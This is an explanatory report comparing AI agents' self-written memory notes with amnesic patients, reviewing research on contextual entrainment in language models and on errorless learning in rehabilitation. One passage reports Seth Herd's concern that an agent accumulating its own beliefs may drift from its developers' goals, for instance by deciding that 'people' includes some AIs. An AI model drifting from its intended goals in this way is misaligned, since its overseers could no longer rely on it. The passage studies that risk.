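# Preventing AI agents from storing their own mistakes in memory: evidence from amnesic patients and from agents

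## Agents that keep notes and patients who cannot form new memories

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps. At each step it uses a tool, such as a command line or a web browser, and picks its next action based on the result. Agents that run for days, or across many tasks, usually write notes and read them back later. If a note is wrong, the agent may keep relying on the mistake long after the work that produced it has ended. People with severe amnesia also tend to repeat mistakes, because they cannot recall that an earlier answer was wrong, and many of them depend on notebooks and reminders. Clinicians have worked on this problem for decades, and some of what they learned may apply to agents.

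This report is about mistakes that agents make themselves. Attackers can also plant false entries in an agent's memory. Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan describe that separate security problem in an essay that Simon Willison (2025) quotes.

### Why an agent needs a memory store

A language model computes its output from the text in its input and from its weights, which are numbers set during training that normally stay fixed once the model is in use. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which presents a framework for describing agents, calls language models "stateless" because nothing persists from one call to the next. An agent seems to remember its earlier steps within a session because they are still in the input. The agent loses them when the session ends or the text outgrows the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. Engineers at Anthropic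 wrote, in a post quoted by VentureBeat, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before".

The usual remedy is a memory store, meaning text or data that sits outside the model and returns to its input on later steps or tasks. Such a store changes behaviour only through the text that comes back, as *Anatomy of Agentic Memory* (2026) points out, and leaves the weights alone. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes the arrangement as two equations:

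$$a_t = \pi(x_t, R(M_t, x_t), g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

At step $t$ the model $\pi$ receives an input $x_t$, such as a user's message or a tool's output, along with its current goals $g_t$ and whatever the function $R$ retrieves from the store $M_t$. It then produces an action $a_t$. The function $U$ computes the next state of the store from the old state, the input, the action, the observed result $o_t$ and any score $r_t$. Because the store influences the action, which in turn influences the store's next state, "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps downstream", in the survey's words.

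An agent can write, retrieve, rewrite or delete entries in a memory store. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a page of developer documentation, describes a simple store that consists of a directory of files. The model writes files with a "create" command, retrieves them with "view", rewrites them with commands that replace or insert text, and removes them with "delete". A standing instruction tells the model to view the directory before doing anything else and to assume that its context might be lost at any moment.

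*Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) proposes that rewriting an entry should preserve the old value and its provenance, a record of where the entry came from and what it depends on. Forgetting would gradually lower an entry's influence without erasing it. Even reading would change the store, because each retrieval would make an entry more prominent.

### One false note

In an invented example, a coding agent is working on a web application whose tests fail because a settings file is missing. An unrelated notice about version 2 of a library appears a few lines above the error in the log, and the agent mistakes it for the cause. It replaces version 3 of the library with version 2. The reinstallation happens to restore the settings file, so the tests pass, and the agent writes "the tests need version 2" to its memory store.

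A week later, the agent starts a new session on a different feature and retrieves the line. Nothing in the line shows that it began as a guess, and the log is no longer in the input. The new feature needs a function that only version 3 has, so the agent writes a clumsy substitute. The tests pass again, and the project's history now contains two successful runs under version 2.

Later, the agent tidies its notes and merges the line with several others into a broader rule: "this project only works with version 2, do not upgrade". This rule covers more than the original note did and is further removed from the evidence. An engineer then finds the original line in an old file and deletes it, but the broader rule and the substitute code remain.

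Automatic deletion might do no better. Anthropic suggests clearing out files that have gone unread for a long time. This would keep the false rule, because the agent reads it every session, and delete the old, unread log that could refute it.

A write gate is a check that decides whether a candidate entry enters the store. The obvious gate, which checks only whether the tests passed, would not have stopped this note either. The tests did pass, but the explanation in the note was wrong.

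### Trajectories, facts and lessons

Agents store three kinds of information, which go wrong in different ways. A trajectory is the raw record of one task attempt, including the actions, observations and outcome. A fact about the world or the user, such as a server's address, comes from a person or a document. A lesson is a rule, summary or skill that a model has inferred from trajectories and stored as text. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) matches similar categories to the psychologist Endel Tulving's three types of human memory: interaction logs to episodic memory (for events), world knowledge to semantic memory (for general knowledge), and code-based skills to procedural memory (for how to do things).

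The match is tidy, but it is little help in understanding error. The trajectory of the first run in the example is an accurate record of a botched diagnosis, and anyone who reread it could find the missing file. A stored fact may be false or out of date, but an agent can often look it up again. The lesson "The tests need version 2" is worded like a fact, with no indication that a model inferred it from a single run. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* holds that agents which retrieve their records verbatim have a faithful account of the past and lack the human capacity to distort it. That is fair for trajectories, but only until a model rewrites them.

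That rewriting is usually called consolidation, which can be confusing because the word has two meanings. In agents it means turning trajectories or older notes into lessons, while in people it means the stabilising of memories over time. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of the human process. A fast one steadies a fragile new memory during or soon after learning, and a slower one replays recent patterns, strengthens and reorganises them, and helps transfer them to the cortex. *The AI Hippocampus* (2026) mixes the two meanings when it introduces agent memory through the psychologists' picture of information passing from short-term to long-term storage. A text file needs no stabilising, so consolidation changed the content of the note about version 2 without making it more durable.

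### What amnesia removes and what it spares

Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form new lasting memories after an injury or illness. Retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories from before the injury or illness. Most patients have some of both. Strokes, encephalitis, loss of oxygen and long-term heavy drinking can cause amnesia, typically by damaging the medial temporal lobes, which contain the hippocampus, or structures deeper in the brain. According to the review *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia*, a patient may retain almost nothing after a distraction of little more than 30 seconds, while language and movement stay largely intact.

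The most famous patient is Henry Molaison, long known in the literature as H.M. When he was 27, surgeons removed tissue from both of his medial temporal lobes to treat his epilepsy. He became severely amnesic for new experiences but could still learn new skills such as mirror drawing, which means tracing a shape while watching only its reflection. *Learning to remember*, a review of research on memory in infancy, credits his case with moving psychologists away from the idea that memory is a single faculty.

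The distinction between explicit and implicit memory matters most for errors. Explicit memory is conscious recollection of a past event, while implicit memory is an effect of past experience on behaviour without that recollection. *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia* retells an old anecdote about the Swiss physician Claparède, who shook an amnesic patient's hand with a pin hidden in his own. The next day she refused to shake hands but could not recall why.

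Laboratory studies of priming, the effect of earlier exposure to an item on how a person responds to it later, give firmer evidence. In a typical test, people read words aloud as they appear on a screen, and they respond faster to words they have already seen. *When Alcoholism Affects Memory Functions* reports that priming helps patients with alcohol-related amnesia about as much as it helps people with normal memory.

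Source memory is memory of where an item came from, for example whether an answer was one's own guess or the teacher's correction. Even healthy people find the source harder to remember than the item, as *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information* notes. According to *Assumptions behind scoring source versus item memory*, studies have often found that amnesic patients and healthy people differ in source memory even when they remember the items equally well. However, *Control the source* summarises evidence that the pattern depends on the injury, since medial temporal damage harms both kinds of memory while frontal damage mainly harms source memory.

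A patient's own wrong guess is therefore a hazard, because priming brings it easily to mind and the patient does not remember that it was wrong. This is the reasoning behind errorless learning, a teaching method that prevents learners from making mistakes during practice. *Memory rehabilitation*, a review of treatments, attributes the correction of errors to explicit memory.

### The store as a notebook

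Patients and agents have been compared in two ways. One comparison likens an agent's memory store to a patient's notebook. Neither the patient nor the model can check an entry against a recollection of the event, so the entry has to contain everything a later reader needs. Nearly everyone who has likened language models to amnesic people has meant this comparison, often using the film *Memento* (2000), whose hero relies on notes, photographs and tattoos. A piece by ezyang, also titled *Memento*, applies it to coding assistants, which have to work out a codebase again in each new chat.

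Boaz Barak (2023), in *Memento and Large Language Models*, argued that notes can in principle be enough, because a Turing machine carries out any computation while consulting only a finite internal state and one cell of its memory at a time. Errors make this harder, but he pointed to error-correcting codes and interactive proofs and concluded that there was no fundamental barrier. An error-correcting code repairs garbled text, but it would preserve a false note like "the tests need version 2". Only something like a proof, which tests the claim itself, would catch that error.

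Barak's own demonstration relied on outside evidence. ChatGPT had produced a plausible argument that there are finitely many primes. Barak asked it to list the questions its answer raised, searched the web for them, and gave it summaries of the results. ChatGPT then answered correctly.

Other researchers have concluded that the model itself needs changing. *TransformerFAM* (2024) offers a new architecture as a possible cure for the models' amnesia. Behrouz and colleagues compare today's models to a patient who knows only the immediate present and the distant past, and they propose networks whose parts update at different speeds. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adopts their analogy and asks how a model could turn what it learns in a session into lasting knowledge.

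*Memento No More* (Alakuijala, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of how well an agent works from notes. An agent built on Llama-3.1-70B answered questions from ToolQA, a benchmark that requires looking up answers in databases and documents. The questions covered six groups of tasks, and people had written hints for each group. The agent answered 96.9 percent of the questions correctly when its input contained only the relevant hints, but 88.4 percent when it contained the hints for all six groups. Alakuijala and colleagues call this drop the "Memento effect".

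To fix this, they trained the hints into the model's weights. One copy of the model saw the hints, and a second copy learned to reproduce the first copy's outputs without seeing the hints. People then looked for recurring mistakes and wrote hints to correct them, which went through the same process. After three rounds, the agent scored 97.9 percent with no hints in its input. It read about 5,600 tokens (words or word fragments) per task, compared with about 75,000 for the untrained agent. On question types that were not in its training, it scored 86.4 percent, slightly below GPT-4o with the full set of hints.

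This is good evidence that a long set of notes can hurt performance even when the notes are correct. It is not evidence about false notes, because people wrote the hints and tuned them until they worked. Training also has a disadvantage when a hint is wrong, because once the mistake is in the weights, there is no entry for anyone to read or delete.

Seth Herd's post *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* compares an agent without lasting memory to an office worker with dense anterograde amnesia. Herd argues that a knowledgeable worker with this condition could do simple tasks from written instructions but would be maddening to supervise, and that few employers would want one for knowledge work. Herd concludes that developers will give agents lasting memory because it is profitable, and worries that an agent which accumulates beliefs may drift from the goals its developers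 intended. For instance, it might store the conclusion that "people" includes some AIs, which would also be a lesson the agent wrote for itself and then relied on. Herd supports this with an argument and some anecdotes about chatbots, and suggests that researchers could test it with existing agents.

### Copying as a kind of priming

Barak, Herd, and Alakuijala and colleagues compare agents to amnesic patients, who lose new memories and depend on notes. They do not discuss priming, which these patients keep. Priming allows a further comparison, because a language model tends to copy text from its input, much as an amnesic patient tends to produce a word that came up earlier.

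The closest parallel is contextual entrainment, a term from *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025). When the sentence "Bananas are yellow" comes before a question about where Greece is, the model scores "yellow" higher as an answer than it otherwise would. Even a random word has this effect, which suggests that meaning doesn't drive it. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measures the effect as a token's log probability when the earlier text precedes the question, minus its log probability given the question alone. The hypothesis is that this difference is positive on average for every token in the earlier text. Researchers have traced part of the effect to particular attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) describes how disabling these heads weakens the effect.

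A slightly raised probability need not change a model's answer, but repeated mistakes do. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) inserted wrong answers into conversations as if the model had given them earlier. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by 37 percent on average. The team also gave seven smaller models four-option science questions after repeating a randomly chosen wrong option ten times. When these models answered wrongly, they chose the repeated option at least 75 percent of the time, compared with the third expected from unbiased wrong guesses. A model's accuracy on a problem before the insertions was a poor predictor of whether it would resist them.

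On controversial claims, the larger models reversed 28 percent of their responses when an opposing view appeared as their own earlier reply, compared with 18 percent when it came from the user. This result is also relevant to notes that an agent writes for itself.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had models keep a running sum over many turns, looking up each number in a list. The researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, even in models with more than 200 billion parameters. But Qwen3 models that reason in writing before they answer did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their written reasoning never referred back to those answers.

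It is unclear how widely that exception applies. In the tests by Nam and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was allowed such reasoning and still lost accuracy. The exception may also not hold for agents with a memory store. The most likely explanation for the Qwen3 result is that the model referred back less, and a memory store is meant to make the model refer back.

A patient's wrong guess primes later answers by leaving a trace in the brain that nobody can remove, so it is surer to prevent the guess. A model, however, copies only what is in its input, and Sinha and colleagues found that removing the earlier turns reduced the harm. A false note therefore affects an agent only while the note, or something derived from it, keeps returning to its input.

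## Laboratory experiments on errorless learning in amnesia

Errorless learning came out of research on animals. In 1963 the psychologist Herbert Terrace taught pigeons to peck a red key for food and leave a green key alone. The usual method was to train a bird on the red key before introducing the green one, which the bird then pecked until it learned that green brought no food. Terrace introduced the green key early in training, at first dark and for only half a second at a time, then gradually made it brighter and showed it for longer. Over 28 sessions, birds trained with this gradual method pecked the green key about 25 times, compared with an average of more than 3,000 times for birds trained in the usual way.

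Page, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *What is the locus of the errorless-learning advantage?*, trace the use of errorless learning from pigeons to children with learning difficulties, and then to people with amnesia. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson studied people with amnesia in *When implicit learning fails* (1994), using a word-stem task that many later experiments copied. A stem is the first few letters of many possible words, such as QU. In the errorful condition, participants guessed which word the experimenter had in mind and heard the answer only after several wrong guesses. In the errorless condition, the experimenter gave the answer at once. Participants later saw the stem again and tried to recall the right word, a test called cued recall.

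The experiment compared people with severe amnesia, healthy older adults and healthy young adults. Lubinsky, Rich and Anderson (2009) report in *Errorless learning and elaborative self-generation in healthy older adults* that all three groups recalled more words after errorless learning, and that the amnesic group gained the most. All 16 amnesic participants learned better without errors. If the method had made no difference, all 16 would have done better with it by chance in only about one in 65,000 experiments.

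To explain the result, Baddeley and Wilson proposed that eliminating errors is one of the main functions of explicit memory, whereas implicit memory produces the strongest response to a cue, whether right or wrong.

### How a wrong guess gains strength

For example, the experimenter asks for a five-letter word beginning with the stem BL, and the patient guesses BLEAK, BLACK and then BLOOD. The experimenter rejects each guess, says that the word is BLIND, and asks the patient to write it down. All four words will now come to mind more easily for a while, but within minutes the patient forgets being told which one was right.

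When the patient is given the same stem again, BLEAK comes to mind more easily than words the patient has not said, so the patient may well repeat it and make it even more likely to come to mind later. With three guesses in each of three rounds, the patient could give up to nine wrong answers while writing BLIND three times. At the final test, several words come to mind and the patient cannot tell which one was correct. After errorless learning, the patient has recently practised only BLIND.

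An incorrect guess can grow stronger even when a correction follows it immediately. *A randomized controlled trial on errorless learning in goal management training* attributes this to Hebbian learning, the principle that connections grow stronger between neurons that fire together. When a response follows a stimulus, the same pattern of activity becomes more likely the next time the stimulus appears, even if the response was incorrect. The correction comes later and can only help if the learner connects it with the guess, an ability that amnesia damages.

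### When patients meet their own errors again

Page and colleagues tested this explanation in two experiments. Wilson was a co-author, so this was partly a defence of her own hypothesis. The first experiment included 23 people with memory impairments after head injuries, strokes, encephalitis and other conditions at least a year earlier. Nine were classed as severely impaired because they recalled nothing of a short story after a delay and scored very low on a test of everyday memory. The other 14 were classed as moderately impaired and retained less than half of what they had first recalled.

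Each participant learned 12 words with guessing and 12 without, about a week apart. For six words in each condition, the experimenters then gave the stem and asked for the first five-letter word that came to mind, which called for implicit memory. For the other six, they asked which word with that stem the participant had written down, which called for explicit memory. A second experiment with 20 people, seven of whom had also been in the first, repeated the procedure and added further tests.

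The table gives the average number of correct words out of six.

| Group and question | Experiment 1, guessing | Experiment 1, no guessing | Experiment 2, guessing | Experiment 2, no guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe, first word that comes to mind | 0.80 | 2.22 | 0.60 | 2.50 |
| Severe, word written down | 0.67 | 1.89 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
| Moderate, first word that comes to mind | 1.07 | 2.86 | 0.80 | 2.40 |
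| Moderate, word written down | 1.21 | 3.29 | 1.80 | 2.10 |

Errorless learning produced reliably higher scores in every comparison but one of the eight, the moderate group's explicit question in the second experiment. In the other seven, the score after guessing was between about a quarter and a little over a third of the score without guessing. Competition between words would produce roughly this ratio. If a patient chose blindly among the right answer and three equally strong errors, they would give the right answer a quarter as often as they would with no competing errors.

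The severely impaired patients had done better on a preliminary test. They heard a different list of words once, rated each word as pleasant or not, and then completed 26 to 29 percent of the stems with words from the list. After three rounds of guessing and correction, they completed only 11 to 13 percent. Healthy people who had never encountered the words produced about 9 percent of them by chance. A single exposure without guessing therefore seems to have helped the patients more than three rounds of guessing and correction, although the two tests used different words that were only approximately matched for how common they are.

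The design slightly favours errorless learning in one way. When a participant guessed the intended word immediately, the experimenters substituted another so that the participant would make an error. This removed some words the participant would have produced anyway. But healthy people produced so few of the words by chance that the substitutions probably explain little of the difference.

The kind of question made no reliable difference in the first experiment. Page and colleagues suggested that participants may have deliberately recalled the studied words even when asked for the first word that came to mind, or may have had so little explicit memory that they answered both questions in the same automatic way. They thought deliberate recall was very unlikely in the severe group, because these patients had very poor recall of anything more than a couple of minutes old.

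Recognition gave a clearer result. In the first experiment, participants judged whether they had written down each of 18 words, of which six were correct answers and 12 were new. Page and colleagues measured how well they could tell the two apart with a statistic called d-prime:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of correct answers that a participant accepts, $F$ is the share of wrong items that the participant accepts, and $z$ converts each share into a position on the normal curve. A value of zero means the participant cannot tell correct answers from wrong items. After guessing, the severe group scored 1.93 and the moderate group 2.31. Judged by this test alone, both groups remembered the words well.

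In the second experiment, the choices included six of each participant's own earlier errors. Participants in the errorless condition had no earlier errors, so the experimenters used another participant's errors instead. The next table shows how often participants said they had written a word down.

| Group and learning condition | Correct answers | Errors shown as choices | New words |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
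| Severe, after guessing | 78% | 50% (own errors) | 9% |
| Moderate, after guessing | 89% | 76% (own errors) | 11% |
| Severe, no guessing | 91% | 26% (another person's errors) | 19% |
| Moderate, no guessing | 81% | 37% (another person's errors) | 13% |

The participants still rejected most new words, but they accepted half or more of their own errors. After guessing, the severe group's d-prime was 1.91 for distinguishing correct answers from new words, but only 0.80 for distinguishing correct answers from their own errors. In the moderate group, the values were 2.16 and 0.35. Participants had this difficulty even though they had written down only the correct answers, three times each, and might have said a given error only once.

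Participants also accepted another person's errors more often than new words, probably because those errors began with the same letters as a correct answer. But they accepted their own errors about twice as often as someone else's. The moderately impaired patients did worse here than the severely impaired ones, so having a little explicit memory did not protect them.

These results show that good recognition can be misleading. A patient who accepts old words and rejects new ones may be responding only to familiarity. That is enough as long as every familiar word is correct, but the patient's own errors are familiar too.

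The second experiment also tested source memory directly. Participants rated eight words for pleasantness and another eight for how easily they could picture them. A few minutes later they picked out the words they had seen and said which rating task each had come from. The severe group identified the source of 46 out of 77 words (60 percent), which was not reliably better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The moderate group identified 62 out of 91 (68 percent), and healthy people identified 112 out of 123 (91 percent).

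Page and colleagues describe source memory as virtually absent in the severe group. This may be slightly too strong, because the result comes from nine patients, one of whom beat chance, and the difference between the severe and moderate groups was not reliable. Both groups clearly had far worse source memory than healthy people, although they could tell old words from new ones quite well.

### The dispute over explicit memory

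The researchers in this debate all accept that errorless learning helped the patients in these experiments, but they disagree about why. Hunkin, Parkin and colleagues (1998) argued in *Are the benefits of errorless learning dependent on implicit memory?* that the benefit comes from whatever explicit memory a patient has left. In their first experiment, the advantage lasted up to 48 hours and also appeared in free recall, where people list what they remember without cues.

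Their second experiment tested implicit memory with word fragments. In errorful learning, a patient might see the stem AR, guess ARCHES and ARROWS, and then learn that the answer was ARTIST. Afterwards the patient would try to complete a fragment showing only the third and fifth letters, T and S. Earlier exposure to the words helped patients complete the fragments about equally after errorless and errorful learning. The errorless advantage appeared only when patients saw the stem and tried to recall the word. Scores on the two tests were uncorrelated, and the words that patients recalled showed no more priming than those they did not. Hunkin and colleagues concluded that implicit memory could not account for the advantage.

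Page and colleagues replied that the fragment test could not have shown whether implicit memory for errors was harming learning. ARCHES and ARROWS do not fit the fragment, so they could not compete with ARTIST however strongly the patient remembered them. This seems right, and it removes the main support for Hunkin and colleagues' conclusion. Lubinsky and colleagues also point out that the experiment had only eight participants and that priming was slightly higher after errorless learning, though not reliably so.

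The lack of a correlation between priming and recall is also weak evidence, because the two scores could be uncorrelated even if implicit memory caused the harm. After errorful learning, competition from errors can keep recall low even when the correct word has been strongly primed. After errorless learning, any explicit memory that a patient still has can raise recall without affecting priming.

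Page and colleagues also argued on logical grounds that if explicit memory were responsible for the errorless advantage, it would have to be good enough to bring both the errors and the correct answer to mind, but too poor to tell them apart. A patient who could tell them apart would reject the errors and do equally well in both conditions. They argued that such a memory is what psychologists normally call implicit.

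This argument is less conclusive than the one about fragments. A patient might consciously recall having said several words beginning with AR without recalling which was right. That would be explicit memory, but it would lack the detail needed to reject an error. Page and colleagues themselves suggested that something like this might be happening in the moderately impaired group. The dispute is partly about how to classify a vague recollection.

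Tailby and Haslam (2003) also supported the explicit account. They compared three groups of patients whose memory impairments differed in severity and found that the less impaired groups recalled more after errorless learning. They reasoned that implicit memory should be about equally good in all three groups, so the groups should have performed equally well if their recall depended on it.

Page and colleagues objected that this confuses two questions. One is what helps people remember words they learned without errors. The other is why errors make them remember fewer. The errorless advantage is a difference between two scores:

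$$\text{advantage} = \text{score without errors} - \text{score with errors}$$

Better explicit memory will naturally raise scores after errorless learning, but that doesn't show why scores are lower after learning with errors. If residual explicit memory produced the advantage of errorless learning, the patients with the least of it should have gained the least. In Tailby and Haslam's own data, the most severely impaired group gained the most, although the differences between groups were not reliable.

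*The advantage of errorless learning for the acquisition of new concepts' labels* (Pitel, Perruchet and colleagues, 2009) has the same problem. Pitel and colleagues taught people in treatment for alcohol dependence the names of ten unfamiliar things, such as an animal called a ratel, in seven daily sessions. The 15 patients who learned with errorless methods named more of them than the 19 who learned by trial and error. In the errorless group, naming scores were strongly correlated with explicit memory (r = 0.82) but not with implicit memory (r = −0.01). Pitel and colleagues concluded that the advantage of errorless learning may depend on explicit memory in these patients. But the correlations involve only scores after errorless learning, so they are not direct evidence about its advantage over trial and error. The patients had only mild to moderate memory problems, and Pitel and colleagues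 cautioned that the explanation might differ in amnesia.

Kessels, te Boekhorst and Postma (2005), in *The contribution of implicit and explicit memory*, present a more serious difficulty for Baddeley and Wilson. They asked 40 young and 40 older adults to learn where everyday objects belonged in a room, and separated the two kinds of memory with a method called the process-dissociation procedure. In its standard form, people first try to reproduce what they learned and then try to avoid reproducing it. If $R$ is the chance of recollecting an item and $A$ is the chance that it comes to mind automatically, the proportions reproduced in the two tests are:

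$$I = R + A(1-R)$$

$$E = A(1-R)$$

$I$ is the proportion of learned items people produce when they try to include them, and $E$ is the proportion they produce when they try to exclude them. A learned item produced during the exclusion test must have come to mind without recollection, so subtracting $E$ from $I$ gives an estimate of recollection.

The older adults had poorer explicit memory and normal implicit memory, so on Baddeley and Wilson's account they should have benefited more from errorless learning than the young adults, but only the young adults benefited. Kessels and colleagues also found that the effects of errorful learning were related to explicit but not implicit memory. None of the participants had amnesia, and the task involved places instead of words, so the result does not refute Baddeley and Wilson's account of severely amnesic patients, but it does make that account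 harder to treat as a general law.

### Do errors come back, or get in the way?

Lubinsky and colleagues looked for implicit traces of people's own errors, which they said no earlier study had done. They tested 19 healthy older adults and 19 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment, a noticeable decline in memory that leaves other thinking and daily life largely unchanged. In one errorful condition, participants made their own wrong guesses about a word. In another, the experimenter read out three wrong words and explained that each could complete the word stem but was not the word to remember.

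Twenty minutes later, participants completed stems with whatever word came to mind, supposedly to help prepare materials for another study. The impaired group produced their own earlier errors more often than chance would predict, but not the errors that the experimenter had read out. The healthy group showed no priming for either kind. This supports the idea that making an error leaves a trace which weak explicit memory fails to control. The healthy group's result complicates the idea a little, because healthy people have implicit memory too. Their errors should have left similar traces, but none showed up, even though the test did not ask them to recollect anything.

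A second study, with 23 people in each group, used sentences with the last word missing. The impaired group wrongly recognised 21 percent of their own errors as correct answers, compared with 5 percent of errors the experimenter supplied. For healthy people, the figures were 6 and 5 percent.

On the recall tests, however, participants in both studies rarely gave an earlier error as an answer, but they recalled fewer correct words after learning with errors. In the first study, participants who saw a related word as a cue recalled 82 percent of the words they had learned without errors and 60 percent of those they had learned with errors. Recall did not depend on whether the errors were their own or the experimenter's. Lubinsky and colleagues concluded that errors mainly interfere with finding the right answer rather than replace it. This effect is milder than an amnesic patient repeating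 the same mistake, and the conclusion may apply only to people with milder impairments.

Producing the answers themselves did not harm participants' recall. In another condition, they worked out the correct word from clues that made errors very unlikely. When there were no errors, they recalled 91 percent of the words they had worked out and 73 percent of those the experimenter had supplied. In the errorful conditions, the experimenter always supplied the correct word in the end, so the study cannot show whether participants would have recovered from their errors better by finding the right answer themselves.

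Interference can affect healthy young people as well. In *Recognition of face-name associations after errorless and errorful learning*, Hammer, Tempelmann and Münte (2013) taught 20 of them the names of 72 unfamiliar faces. For some faces, participants heard only the correct name. For others, they first heard one or two wrong names, clearly identified as wrong ("This is not Klaus. This is Dieter."). They then tried to choose the right name for each face from three options while lying in a brain scanner. They were correct 60 percent of the time after hearing no wrong names, 54 percent after one and 52 percent after two. After adjusting these scores for wrong choices, Hammer and colleagues found a reliable difference only between no wrong names and two.

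The options included wrong names that participants had already heard, along with new wrong options. The result therefore shows that a familiar wrong answer is harder to reject than a new one, but not that hearing a wrong name weakened the memory of the right one, a possibility that Hammer and colleagues mention.

When participants chose correctly, brain scans showed more activity in areas of the left prefrontal cortex and the parietal cortex for faces they had learned with two wrong names than for faces they had learned with none. Hammer and colleagues interpret the extra activity as a sign of the effort of checking competing memories. They had expected the same pattern in the anterior cingulate cortex, which other researchers have linked to monitoring errors, but activity there did not depend on how participants had learned the names.

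Brain scans show only that activity and competition occur together. An earlier study, *Errorless and errorful learning modulated by transcranial direct current stimulation* (Hammer, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2011), altered brain activity directly. The researchers applied a weak electric current to the scalps of 18 healthy volunteers to make the left prefrontal cortex less active. Compared with a sham treatment, the current impaired memory for words the volunteers had learned by guessing but had no detectable effect on memory for words they had learned without errors. In a second group, a current intended to make the same area more active did not improve memory. The results suggest that people need the prefrontal cortex more when they have errors to reject, which fits the evidence that frontal damage mainly harms source memory.

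### A prediction about marking errors

The dispute over mechanism is not settled. Page and colleagues make a good case that implicit memory alone can produce the errorless advantage in severe amnesia, but their evidence that the severe group lacked explicit memory comes from only a few patients. In people with milder impairments, vague recollections may also contribute. Their first experiment gave weak evidence that moderately impaired patients benefit more from errorless learning than severely impaired ones, and their second gave weak evidence of the opposite. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to measure both kinds of memory, and compare errorless with errorful learning, in the same severely amnesic patients.

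The two accounts differ less on how to handle stored mistakes than the dispute suggests. In both, errors cause harm when a wrong answer returns and the learner cannot tell that it is wrong. Page and colleagues call such errors "unmarked". The prediction for any learner, whether a person or an agent, is that its own errors will do the most harm when nothing marks them as errors, so a reliable mark should reduce the harm.

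Correcting an error helps only if the person remembers the correction when the error comes to mind again. The patients in these experiments heard that their guesses were wrong. Page and colleagues also had them write down the correct answers to make those words distinctive, but this helped little because the patients could not recall which words they had written. Healthy older adults in Lubinsky and colleagues' experiments received the same corrections, could remember them, and seldom mistook their own errors for correct answers.

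Marking an error as wrong may not remove the harm entirely. The young adults who heard "This is not Klaus" had good memories and an explicit warning, and they still did somewhat worse. But they had to remember the warning, whereas a note in a memory store can include it in the text. None of these experiments gave patients a written list of their guesses with the wrong ones crossed out, so the prediction goes beyond the clinical evidence. The prediction would be false if learners who could see such a list at the test were misled by their errors as often as those who could not.

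## Rehabilitation trials and the benefits of making errors

Outside the laboratory, people with amnesia need to learn a carer's name, the way to the dining room or how to run a washing machine, for example. Errorless learning helps with some of these tasks, but less consistently than it did with word stems. Some people with brain injuries do better when therapists let them make mistakes and teach them to notice when they have made one.

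### Pooled results

To compare studies that score learning in different ways, researchers convert each result into an effect size. A common version divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary:

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{errorless}} - M_{\text{errorful}}}{SD}$$

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

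*Implicit learning in memory rehabilitation* (Kessels and de Haan, 2003) pooled the early studies of amnesic patients that used errorless learning or the method of vanishing cues, in which a teacher shows a whole word and then removes its letters one at a time. According to a summary in *Structured relearning of activities of daily living in dementia* (Voigt-Radloff, de Werd and colleagues, 2017), the pool included 192 patients, and errorless learning had a large advantage over trial and error.

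*Errorless Learning in the Rehabilitation of Memory in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (2012) is a later meta-analysis of nine studies of people with mild cognitive impairment or dementia, with only 110 participants in total. The average effect was 0.65, with a confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.89, but only three of the individual results were reliable. Meta-analyses of small studies often exaggerate a benefit, because small studies that find nothing are less likely to be published.

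The newest pooled result comes from *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effects of errorless motor learning* (Wong, Yuen and colleagues, 2026), which combined 31 experiments on movement skills such as throwing and golf putting, with 1,509 participants in total. In this research, "errorless" usually means starting with an easy version of the task and gradually making it harder. The method made almost no difference to how often people succeeded across all participants (an effect of 0.05), but the effect was 0.80 among people with impairments.

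This resembles the laboratory finding that amnesic patients gained more than healthy people. But the impairments included autism, intellectual disability, stroke and the loss of a leg, so forgetting corrections can hardly explain all of the benefit. Wong and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as low or very low. *An examination of the cognitive and affective processes in errorless motor learning*, a study protocol from November 2025, notes that researchers have not yet tested the proposed explanations for the benefit.

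### Names, routes and laundry

Jonathan Evans, Barbara Wilson and colleagues (2000) ran nine experiments with people whose memory problems followed brain injuries. Errorless learning helped patients learn names when they later received the first letter as a cue. It did not help them learn routes or program an electronic organiser, which required them to recall new associations deliberately. The most severely amnesic patients gained the most from errorless learning, though perhaps only when the test came soon after learning.

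Studies of Korsakoff's syndrome are similarly uneven. This severe form of amnesia results from a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually after years of heavy drinking, and often impairs planning and judgement as well. In *Procedural Learning and Memory Rehabilitation in Korsakoff's Syndrome*, Oudman, Nijboer and colleagues (2015) found only four studies of errorless learning in these patients, one of them their own.

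In the earliest trial, a single patient learned to enter information into an electronic memory aid more successfully when kept from making errors. In the next, eight patients learned invented names for faces. They did best with errorless methods, but a week later they remembered almost nothing, whichever method they had used. In another, ten patients learned two routes around the hospital grounds over four days. On one route they guessed at each turn until they were right, and on the other the experimenter told them which way to go. They learned both routes equally well, but they made few errors on either, so errorless learning had little to prevent.

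In the study by Oudman and colleagues, 16 patients learned to do laundry with a washing machine, eight by each method. The groups did equally well over eight sessions, but the errorless group did better after a month without practice. The advantage for names, by contrast, had gone after a week. One possible reason for the difference is that people with Korsakoff's syndrome keep practical skills much better than facts. It could also be due to chance, since each group had only eight patients.

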